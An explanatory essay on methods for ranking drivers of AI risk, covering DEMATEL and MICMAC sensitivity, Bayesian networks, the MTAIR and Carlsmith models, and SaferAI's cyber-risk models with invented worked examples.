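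The top row is MICMAC's settled order, and the bottom row is the direct ranking. Benzi and Klymko point out that scores change extremely fast near the smallest workable divisor, while the order hardly changes. In the example, race pressure's total is 107 with a divisor of 3 and 12 with a divisor of 3.5, but the order is the same. A very large total can therefore just mean that the divisor is close to the smallest workable value.

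An analyst would get a divisor of 3 by using the largest single score, which is one of the alternatives that Chen and Huang test. In their four-factor example, the third factor affects the fourth most strongly under the conventional divisor, but two of the alternatives give a different result. Dividing by the largest score in that example makes the links so strong that the sum of paths doesn't converge, so part of the difference comes from a divisor that is too small.

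Very small divisors can also give misleading rankings. *Localization of eigenvector centrality in networks with a cut vertex* (2018) found that rankings based on the dominant eigenvector, which normally determines MICMAC's order, can be unreliable because the scores concentrate in one part of the network. Katz centrality, a network measure similar to DEMATEL's row sums, is much more robust because it gives long paths less weight, but it becomes less robust as the divisor approaches the largest eigenvalue.

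An analyst could base the divisor on experts' judgments of a few whole paths. In the example, race pressure affects deployment directly (2) and through weak evaluation (2, then 1). After scaling, the indirect path is worth 1/*s* of the direct link, where *s* is the divisor. If an expert thinks race pressure speeds up deployment a quarter as much through weak evaluation as it does directly, the implied divisor is 4. If answers about different paths imply very different divisors, no single divisor suits the map.

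Influence also doesn't have to fade by the same proportion at each step. Another rule that Benzi and Klymko discuss divides the contribution of paths of *k* steps by *k*! (1, 2, 6, 24 and so on), so each further step reduces a path's weight by a larger factor. Applied to the unscaled example, this rule gives race pressure 41.5, compute 33.4 and deployment 33.2. Race pressure is clearly first, but compute and deployment are nearly tied.

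### Cutting weak links

Analysts often remove weak links to make the diagram easier to read. If they do this before the calculation, they also remove every path that used those links. In the invented example, deleting all the links with a score of 1 leaves race pressure and deployment tied at 1.25 each, with a divisor of 6. Race pressure loses its link to compute, and deployment loses its link to weak evaluation. The link from weak evaluation to deployment is also deleted, so weak evaluation now adds to race pressure's influence only through its own direct effect on harm.

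DEMATEL's users more often apply a threshold afterwards, to the total influence matrix. *A Multicriteria Decision Making Approach to Study the Barriers to the Adoption* (2019), which examines what is holding back self-driving cars, uses the average entry plus one standard deviation. In the invented example, that comes to about 0.48, and only six effects exceed it:

- compute on deployment
- race pressure on weak evaluation, deployment and harm
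- weak evaluation on harm
- deployment on harm

A diagram of these six would mislead anyone who took it for the panel's map. The panel scored the direct effect of race pressure on harm as zero, but the diagram has an arrow between them because the indirect paths add up to 0.53. The diagram also leaves out deployment's effect on race pressure (0.42), so it shows no loops, although loops contributed to every driver's score.

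The threshold can also change the ranking if someone recalculates the row sums after applying it. One of Ebrahimi's examples has four factors and a threshold of 0.774. In the full total matrix, factor 4 ranks second with 3.63 and factor 2 ranks third with 3.53. Removing the entries below the threshold reverses their order, with factor 2 at 2.93 and factor 4 at 2.86, because factor 4 loses an entry of 0.769 that missed the threshold by 0.005. It is safest to take the ranking from the full matrix and use the threshold only for drawing the diagram.

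### Effects in opposite directions

The usual MICMAC and DEMATEL scales have no negative scores, so a panel can record that racing strongly affects testing but not whether it makes testing better or worse. Companies have sometimes increased their safety work when customers and governments were watching. If the panel believed that race pressure normally reduced weak evaluation in this way, it would score that link −2 instead of +2 on a scale that allowed negative scores.

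If the analyst uses absolute values, race pressure's total effect on harm is 0.53. If the analyst keeps the signs of the effects, the total falls to 0.04, because racing speeds up deployment, which increases harm, but also improves testing, which reduces harm by nearly as much.

The 0.04 is the net change in harm when race pressure rises, and the 0.53 measures how much influence passes through the map in either direction. Both should be reported, because the net change alone would make race pressure look unimportant, while the 0.53 alone would suggest that racing is dangerous overall. The net change also switches sign if the link from race pressure to deployment is weighted 1 instead of 2. It becomes −0.07, which would mean that racing slightly reduces harm.

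Summing a row of signed effects can also hide influence. A driver that raises one variable by 0.5 and lowers another by 0.5 has a row sum of zero, even though it affects both. To measure influence on the whole system, it is better to add up the absolute values and keep the signed effect on each variable separately.

Fuzzy cognitive maps keep the signs, but their results depend on the squashing function. In the earlier example, which used tanh, raising race pressure from 0 to 1 raises deployment by 0.73 and weak evaluation by 0.66. With the logistic function, the same change raises deployment by 0.12 and weak evaluation by 0.19. Switching functions therefore reverses which of the two is affected more, even though the weights are identical.

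### What published sensitivity studies found

Published tests suggest that first place can stay the same under some changes that reorder the places below it. Most of these tests use a single map or a deliberately chosen example, so they can't show how often rankings change in general.

Villacorta, Masegosa and colleagues, in *Sensitivity analysis in the Scenario Method*, tested MICMAC on a study of rural areas with 50 variables. They used a search algorithm to look for the smallest changes to the matrix that would alter the rankings most. The algorithm could change at most 30 of the 2,500 cells, each by no more than one point.

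One of the algorithm's solutions changed a single cell, the effect of food demand on how local government is organised, from 0 to 1. Food demand rose from 29th to 27th in indirect influence, and the variables in 11th and 12th place swapped. The largest move was in indirect dependence, where local government rose from 49th to 45th. With fewer than four changed cells, the algorithm found larger effects. Turning the old influence and dependence rankings into the new ones took more than 30 of a possible 100 edits.

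The study searched for the worst case, so random mistakes by experts would usually change the ranking less. The number of edits also exaggerates the disruption, because one variable that moves up ten places pushes ten others down by one. The study is more useful for finding the few links that a panel should discuss again than for estimating how reliable the whole ranking is.

In a later study of the same map, Villacorta, Masegosa and colleagues (2012), in *A Linguistic Approach to Structural Analysis in Prospective Studies*, replaced each score with a fuzzy number, which represents a word such as "strong" by a lowest, a most typical and a highest value. The direct ranking barely changed, and none of its top ten variables moved more than one place. The indirect ranking changed more:

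| Variable number | Indirect rank, ordinary scores | Indirect rank, fuzzy scores |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 | 1 |
| 19 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 25 | 4 | 7 |
| 32 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 23 | 7 | 8 |
| 18 | 8 | 6 |
| 14 | 9 | 10 |
| 24 | 10 | 12 |

The original scores help explain this pattern. The leader was about 16% ahead of the runner-up, while fourth and ninth place were less than 7% apart. Villacorta and colleagues take the similarity of the rankings as support for their method. The similarity also suggests that the leader on this map doesn't depend on the exact coding, although second place does.

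With fuzzy scores, the analyst also has to decide when to reduce each range to a single number. *Defuzzify firstly or finally* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2014) gives a constructed DEMATEL example with five factors, A to E, in which the timing changes the ranking. Converting the ranges before the calculation puts D first on relation, with a score of 1.00 to E's 0.60. Converting them afterwards puts E first, with 0.72 to D's 0.66. A and C swap places on both relation and prominence, but B, D and E are the top three on prominence either way.

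Li and colleagues recommend converting at the end, because this keeps the experts' uncertainty in the calculation for longer. They looked for cases where the two procedures disagree, so their example shows that the order can change but not how often it does. The choice of index also matters in their figures. The ranking by total influence given is B, D, E, A, C in both versions, and the reversals appear only after the analyst adds or subtracts influence received.

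#### Do groups hold when places do not?

Defenders of these methods can reasonably say that the difference between fourth and sixth place is unimportant as long as the drivers near the top stay near the top. Arcade and colleagues read their results partly in this way, sorting variables into four broad types by whether they exert a lot of influence or a little and whether they receive a lot or a little.

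Their African development study supports this defence. Nearly every variable changed rank between the direct and the MICMAC rankings, but 16 of the top 20 and 17 of the bottom 20 stayed in their groups, and none moved from one group to the other. A government that wanted a long list of influential variables would have got a similar one from either ranking.

Groups help less when the boundary between them falls among similar scores. In the rural study, a "top ten" would include variable 24 with ordinary scores and exclude it with fuzzy ones. In the invented example, race pressure and deployment are the top two with any divisor above 3.6, but compute takes second place below that. An analyst should put the boundary at a clear gap in the scores, and should not claim groups if there is no such gap.

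### Testing a ranking

A study of AI risk drivers could test its own ranking by repeating the calculation many times:

1. Resample the experts. Draw a new panel of the same size at random from the real one, allowing the same person to appear more than once. Keep each person's matrix whole, so that opinions about different links stay together.
2. Vary every link within its range. The range can come from the experts' own lowest and highest plausible scores.
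3. Repeat these two steps with several scales, divisors and methods, and with signs if the panel gave them.
4. Count how often each driver comes first and how often each pair changes places.

In step 3, the analyst needs alternative scales that keep "weak" below "medium" and "medium" below "strong". In *Scale dependence in weight and rate multicriteria decision methods*, Abbas and Hupman simulated random decisions for a simpler method, in which people rate options on several criteria and weight the criteria. They measured how sensitive the rankings were to order-preserving changes of scale. The same approach would suit a causal map.

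A small version of the test is possible on the invented example, which has no real experts to resample. Its ten links allow 18 changes of one point that stay on the scale from 0 to 3. Making each change separately, with two different divisors, gives these results:

| Result | Divisor 6 | Divisor 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Race pressure ranks first | 13 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| Deployment ranks first | 5 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
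| Race pressure and deployment take the top two places | 16 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Compute ranks above weak evaluation | 16 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

Race pressure also ranks above compute, and deployment above weak evaluation, in all 36 calculations. The results support naming race pressure and deployment as the two leading drivers, but not ranking one above the other.

The results for each divisor belong in separate columns. Pooling them would put race pressure first in 19 of 36 cases, but that figure depends on how many divisors of each size the analyst tried. For the same reason, 13 out of 18 doesn't mean a 72% chance that race pressure is really the most influential driver.

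The analyst must also decide whether to vary the links separately or together. If one expert gives high scores to everything that race pressure affects, several links are too strong at once, and varying them one at a time would understate the uncertainty. Resampling whole experts captures some of this shared error. The study of self-driving cars instead divided its experts into three groups by years of experience and recalculated the results with six alternative sets of weights. This can show whether the ranking depends on the most experienced experts, but it may miss the effect of one person with unusual views.

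If the panel was unsure about a zero in the matrix, a sensitivity test should vary it like any other score. The small test above varied only the nonzero scores. If deployment also had a weak effect on compute, because revenue pays for chips, deployment would rank first even with a divisor of 6.

If every expert makes the same mistake, all the resampled panels will contain it, and the ranking will look more secure than it is.

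## Does a high influence score show where to intervene?

A high influence score shows that changing one driver would affect many of the others, but not whether anyone should try to change it. That decision also depends on information an influence matrix doesn't contain: how far people can move the driver, what that would cost, how long it would take, and whether a measure later in the causal chain would stop the damage anyway.

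### What the score leaves out

In the invented five-variable example, the total effect on harm was 0.53 for race pressure and 0.63 for weak evaluation. Suppose a government can spend its budget either on an agreement that lowers race pressure by 5% or on outside testing that lowers weak evaluation by 30%. If effects are proportional, the agreement reduces harm by 0.53 × 0.05 = 0.03 and the testing by 0.63 × 0.30 = 0.19. If the agreement lowered race pressure by 40% instead, it would reduce harm by 0.21, more than the testing. The decision depends almost entirely on how much each driver can be changed, which nobody asked the panel to estimate. Longterm Wiki's *Parameter Table*, a draft list of conditions that affect AI's future, rates changeability and impact separately.

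Where to intervene also depends on how long an intervention takes. An agreement that takes five years to negotiate comes too late for a system that a company releases next year, though it may still be useful long after today's tests are obsolete.

The scores also aren't probabilities. If a panel doubled every entry in its matrix, DEMATEL's scaling divisor would double too, and every result would stay the same. A panel that thinks an AI catastrophe is likely and one that thinks it is very unlikely can therefore produce identical total influence scores, although the first would presumably want to spend far more on prevention.

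MICMAC and DEMATEL add up the contributions of different causes, but some causes do harm only in combination. An AI-assisted cyberattack requires a capable model and someone who wants to misuse it, so removing either prevents the attack. On an influence map, each has its own arrow to harm, so removing one appears to leave the other's contribution in place. When causes are substitutes, the map can instead overstate the benefit of removing one. If either of two companies would release the same dangerous system, stopping only one achieves little, even if its arrow to harm is strong.

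### Probabilities instead of scores

A Bayesian network is a map of variables that uses probabilities instead of influence scores. Each variable has a few possible states, such as "intense" and "relaxed" for race pressure. The variables with arrows leading to it are its parents, and a table gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. The table can represent causes that only work together. For example, the probability of an attack can be zero unless both the capable model and the attacker are present.

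In the following invented network, a company has built a system with a dangerous capability:

| Probability that | Intense race | Relaxed race |
|---|---|---|
| tests miss the danger | 60% | 20% |
| the company releases the system if tests miss the danger | 90% | 70% |
| the company releases the system if tests find the danger | 20% | 10% |

A release causes serious harm 20% of the time, and there is no harm without a release. In an intense race, the probability of release is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, so the probability of harm is 12.4%. In a relaxed race, the probability of release is 0.22 and the probability of harm is 4.4%. The total effect of an intense race is therefore to raise the probability of harm by 8 percentage points.

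#### Observing a driver and setting it

Suppose the race is intense half the time. When we observe that a company's tests have found the danger, the probability of harm is 2.7%. If a regulator made sure that every company's tests found it, the probability would be 3.0%. The second figure is higher because the regulator improves the tests without relaxing the race. When we only observe that the tests found the danger, the race is more likely to be relaxed, and companies in a relaxed race are also less likely to release a system they know is dangerous.

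To calculate the effect of setting a driver, the analyst deletes the arrows leading into it, fixes its state and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Judea Pearl, who formalised Bayesian networks, later developed do-calculus, a mathematical framework for predicting the effects of interventions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with 22 experts, lists this work among the foundations of the field.

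The answer depends on how accurate the causal map is. An analyst who leaves out a common cause of racing and weak tests, such as the models' capability, will attribute some of its effect on weak tests to racing. Experts who fill in an influence matrix have the same difficulty, because they have to score what would happen if someone changed a driver, but they have mostly seen drivers change without intervention, often several at once.

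#### Direct and mediated effects

Racing leads to harm in this network by making the tests worse and by making companies more willing to release a system whatever the tests show. If the race were intense but the tests stayed as good as in a relaxed one, the probability of release would be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34, and the probability of harm would be 6.8%. The direct effect is the difference between this figure and the one for a relaxed race, which is 2.4 percentage points. The other 5.6 points are the mediated effect, which passes through the tests. By this calculation, 70% of racing's effect is indirect.

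We could equally imagine a relaxed race in which the tests are as bad as in an intense one. The probability of harm is then 9.2%, which makes the mediated effect 4.8 points, or 60% of the total. The two answers differ because racing and bad tests reinforce each other. Racing adds 4 points to the probability of harm when the tests miss the danger, but only 2 points when they find it. An influence matrix has a single score for the direct link from race pressure to deployment, so it can't represent this interaction, and its division between direct and indirect influence may not exist in the world.

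### Blocking a late step

Now add an independent review that stops 80% of dangerous releases, whatever the company's own tests found. The table compares it with perfect tests:

| Measure | Harm in an intense race | Harm in a relaxed race | Total effect of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 4.4% | 8.0 points |
| Tests always find the danger | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.0 points |
| Review stops 80% of dangerous releases | 2.5% | 0.9% | 1.6 points |

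The review removes four-fifths of racing's effect on harm without making the race less intense. It also leaves a lower chance of harm than ending the race would, which is 4.4%. The review affects every path from racing to harm because they all pass through the release. Someone who chose a target by counting outgoing arrows would have started with race pressure instead, because it has the most in this network.

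Data on phishing (deceptive emails that trick people into giving away information or access) give a rough idea of how large such an effect could be. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, cite an experiment in which automated, AI-personalised phishing had a click rate of 54%, compared with 12% for traditional attacks. In the same experiment, the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages. If a filter worked that well in practice, and the messages that got through were as persuasive as the rest, the click rate would fall from 54% to about 1.5%, which would more than cancel the advantage AI had given the attackers. But attackers would rewrite their messages until more of them got through, so the benefit would be smaller.

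A late barrier can also fail because of the pressure it is meant to contain. Suppose companies in an intense race hurry or lobby reviewers so much that the reviewers stop only 40% of dangerous releases. The probability of harm is then 7.4%, and ending the race would be the better choice. Engineers switched off the emergency brake on Uber's car, another late barrier, partly because of competition.

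Reviewers can also stop only what reaches them. A thief who steals the model, or a company that uses it internally without releasing it, bypasses the review. Lower race pressure might help in those cases too, and against dangers that nobody has thought to put on the map. This possible benefit is the best argument for working on a remote driver even when it is hard to change.

### Feedback and time steps

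Standard Bayesian networks can't contain loops. If deployment affects race pressure and race pressure affects deployment, the analyst can't work out the probability of either without already knowing the other. The usual solution is to give each variable a separate copy for each period, so that deployment in one quarter affects race pressure in the next. The arrows then point forward in time, so they can't form a loop.

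Suppose developers build a new dangerous system each quarter, and releasing one raises the probability of an intense race in the following quarter from 40% to 70%. An intense race raises the probability of a release in the same quarter by 40 percentage points. One release therefore makes another more likely by 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 points, in the next quarter, by 1.4 points in the quarter after that, and by 0.2 points in the one after. The effect shrinks at each step, much as in DEMATEL, but here the rate comes from the probabilities rather than a scaling divisor. Each step also has a date, so the analyst can see whether an effect would arrive in time to matter.

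This requires asking experts more questions. A yes-or-no variable with *k* yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ probabilities, which is 8 for three parents and 1,024 for ten. If four drivers each depend on all four in the previous quarter, the experts must supply 64 probabilities, compared with 12 scores for an influence matrix. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues say time steps are technically feasible but warn that they substantially increase both the number of parameters and the uncertainty.

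### Models of catastrophic AI risk

Early work on AI risk mapped disagreements before quantifying them. Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram of the main disputes about catastrophic AI risk, and the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) built on it. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Davidmanheim, 2021) presented a preliminary version and a plan to turn it into software that could take probability estimates. The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), described a first implementation. It covered the routes to high-level machine intelligence, how quickly capabilities might grow, what safety research could achieve and how people might lose control. Because the map connects hypotheses, it helps people find where they disagree, but it doesn't rank the conditions that cause harm.

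A later post from the project, *A Model-Based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, quantified the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about the danger from power-seeking AI. Carlsmith had divided the argument into six propositions, each conditional on the ones before, from whether the relevant systems will be feasible to build to whether a takeover would destroy humanity's potential. Multiplying the six probabilities gives the chance of catastrophe. The median among the experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report was 9.15%, but the estimates varied widely. In the distribution the modellers fitted to these estimates, about 10% of experts would put the chance above 17%, and 5% would put it above 27%. A few reviewers were reluctant to accept the division into six steps, so the model has no result for them.

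This kind of model shows how much each step influences the outcome, but not where to intervene. It multiplies six probabilities, so halving any one of them halves the chance of catastrophe, and every step has the same proportional influence. The steps differ in how far each probability can be reduced and what resources that would take, which the model does not include.

The model also leaves out much of the danger that a map of risk drivers should cover. A commenter who held a workshop on it reported that its focus on power-seeking systems overlooks structural dangers, in which rapid change leads to catastrophe without any obvious bad actor. Racing could contribute to these dangers as well as to a takeover, but the model would include only its contribution to a takeover.

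Building such a model by hand takes weeks. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, cut this to minutes by having language models read an argument, extract its causal structure and then add probabilities. Meyer applied the system to Carlsmith's argument, and describes the extraction as imperfect and the validation as preliminary.

*Bucknall Case Study*, from the same project, covers the unweighted map by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen. Their paper gave few explicit probabilities, so the people who extracted the network inferred ranges from phrases such as "probably enhances" and "may intensify". The resulting figures mostly reflect how those people interpreted the wording, though they look like Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's own estimates. In the *Discussion* chapter, Meyer argues that even a partly accurate formal model improves on conflicting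 mental models that nobody has written down, and that failed extractions can expose ambiguities in the original argument. This is a good defence of the network's structure but a weaker one of its numbers. Meyer responds separately to the objection that exact probabilities for unprecedented events create false confidence, citing the system's design.

### Models of cyber risk

Cyberattacks are easier to model than an AI takeover because they already happen. Jackson and colleagues' paper on risk thresholds proposes using Bayesian networks to decide when AI has made cyberattacks intolerably dangerous. Their example connects variables such as an AI system's command of language and an organisation's email filters to the probability that an employee opens a malicious email. An analyst can vary one input at a time to see which has the largest effect, or work backwards from an outcome to its most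 likely causes. The researchers hope a network like this could answer questions such as which defensive measure reduces risk the most. Their network is only an illustration, though. They found plenty of evidence on phishing but no standard method for converting AI test results into probabilities.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built quantitative models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each model, expected annual damage is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

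The probability of success is itself a product, because an attacker has to get into a network, run code there, gain higher access rights and so on, and failure at any necessary step ends the attack. If an attacker can try two independent methods for a necessary step, and each works half the time, the step succeeds 75% of the time. Blocking one method only lowers that to 50%, while blocking both stops the attack. A defender needs to know whether an arrow stands for a necessary step or for one option among several, and an influence score doesn't show which.

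#### Shapley attribution

To find out which factor was responsible for the added risk from AI, Murray and colleagues used Shapley values, a method for dividing a total among the things that produced it. The analyst switches the factors from their values without AI to their values with AI, one after another, and notes how much the risk rises at each switch. Since the result can depend on the order, the analyst averages over all possible orders. For factor *i* out of *n*,

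φᵢ = (1 / n!) Σ [ f(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − f(Pᵢ) ]

where the sum runs over all n! orders, Pᵢ is the set of factors switched before *i*, and *f* is the risk when only the factors in the brackets have changed.

Suppose the expected damage without AI is $100 million a year. AI doubles the number of attackers and raises their success rate from 10% to 40%, so the damage rises to $800 million. If we count the increase in attackers first, it adds $100 million and the higher success rate adds $600 million. If we count the success rate first, it adds $300 million and the increase in attackers adds $400 million. Averaged over the two orders, the increase in attackers adds $250 million and the higher success rate adds $450 million.

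Murray and colleagues took the logarithm of the risk first, which turns the product into a sum and makes the order irrelevant. Each factor's share then depends only on how much AI multiplies it. The factor of 8 in the example is three doublings (2 × 2 × 2). The success rate accounts for two of them, so its share is two-thirds and the attackers' share is one-third.

None of the four factors clearly drove the added risk across the nine models. A factor that was crucial in one kind of attack could be insignificant in another, and attempts per attacker never had the largest share. These findings are tentative. Human experts estimated the effects of AI for only one of the nine models, and a language model playing five different experts estimated the rest. Some factors had negative shares, partly because the language model's ranges were narrower than those of the baseline figures. Murray and colleagues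 advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

DEMATEL and MICMAC count paths, using the strengths of the links to calculate how much influence a driver could have, whether or not the driver has changed. Shapley attribution divides a change in the outcome among the factors that changed. In the example, damage per attack gets a Shapley share of zero because AI did not change it, but halving it (with better backups, say) would still halve the total. A factor with a large Shapley share accounts for much of the increase, but it may not be the easiest to fix.

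The method also depends on which factors the analyst lists. A race between companies could increase both the number of attackers and their success rate by putting better AI models on the market sooner. Racing is not a factor in these risk models, so it gets no share of its own, and its effect is counted in the shares of the factors it influences.

#### Bottlenecks

SaferAI, the organisation behind the cyber models, used a second measure to look for the steps where attackers are most likely to fail. For each step *t*, the measure is −log pₜ divided by the sum of −log p over all the steps, where pₜ is the probability of getting through step *t* once the earlier steps have succeeded. A step that nearly always succeeds scores close to zero.

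The two measures can point to different steps. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a SaferAI post about the models, gives results for ransomware attacks on small companies, the only scenario with estimates from human experts. AI systems of late 2025 increased the attackers' chance of success mostly by helping them gain higher access rights. They gave little help with moving between machines inside the network, which became the bigger obstacle. A defender could try to counter AI's help with access rights or make moving between machines even harder. SaferAI rightly leaves this choice to the defender, because neither measure includes the cost of the two defences. The pattern also may not last, since the help was spread more evenly across the steps in the version of the model with more capable AI.

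### What nobody has been able to check

As with an influence map, the basic weakness of these models is that nobody can compare them with the catastrophes they describe. Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop paper that these catastrophes haven't happened and that near misses are poorly documented. They suggest testing parts of a model instead, for example by measuring how much AI helps novices with a task and comparing the result with the experts' estimate.

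Most current models also treat their parameters as independent. If two steps each succeed half the time, both succeed 25% of the time when they are independent, but 50% of the time when success at one guarantees success at the other. AI capabilities tend to improve together, so a system good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. Modelling the connections takes a lot of work, because ten parameters form 45 pairs. A bad estimate of a connection could also distort the results more than leaving it out.

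Most models are also static. A commenter on SaferAI's post objected that attacks would multiply if they became very profitable, and that defenders would spend more if they were losing too much. The commenter suspected that experts would do better to estimate the total damage directly, taking such reactions into account. SaferAI agreed that the static structure was probably the biggest drawback for now, but replied that a single estimate of the total wouldn't show where the risk comes from. Both can be right, because one model may not be suited to both forecasting damage and guiding prevention.

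### Screening drivers and setting priorities

An influence map takes much less time and money than any of these models. SaferAI's study of a single ransomware scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, and each expert made 50 estimates per round. A panel can score a four-driver map in minutes and a 20-driver map in an afternoon. The map can contain loops without special treatment, and it can include drivers such as race pressure, for which few experts could give a meaningful probability.

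That makes it a reasonable first screening. A driver with a surprisingly high total score is worth examining, and the paths behind the score show which links to study. Jackson and colleagues argue that rough models can be useful in combination. Two models may give very different figures for annual damage but still rank one measure above another, and that shared ranking may matter more for a decision than accuracy. An influence map could be one of those models if someone has used it to compare measures as well as drivers.

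The argument against using the map to set priorities is that readers can mistake its ranking of influence for a list of priorities. A funder who sees race pressure in first place may fund efforts to reduce it without asking whether they could work. Another may give up on race pressure because it is hard to reduce, and overlook a safeguard later in the causal chain that would block most of its effect. Adding a cost column to the ranking wouldn't solve this, because money goes to specific measures rather than to drivers, and one measure can change several links at once.

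After the screening, a panel could therefore score specific measures. For a mandatory outside review, for example, the panel would estimate how many dangerous releases the review would stop in its first year, how that number would change if a rival were about to launch, and what the review would cost. The shortlist should include drivers that strongly affect harm as well as those that strongly influence the system. In the invented example, a shortlist of the two most influential drivers would have left out weak evaluation, which had the second-largest effect on harm.
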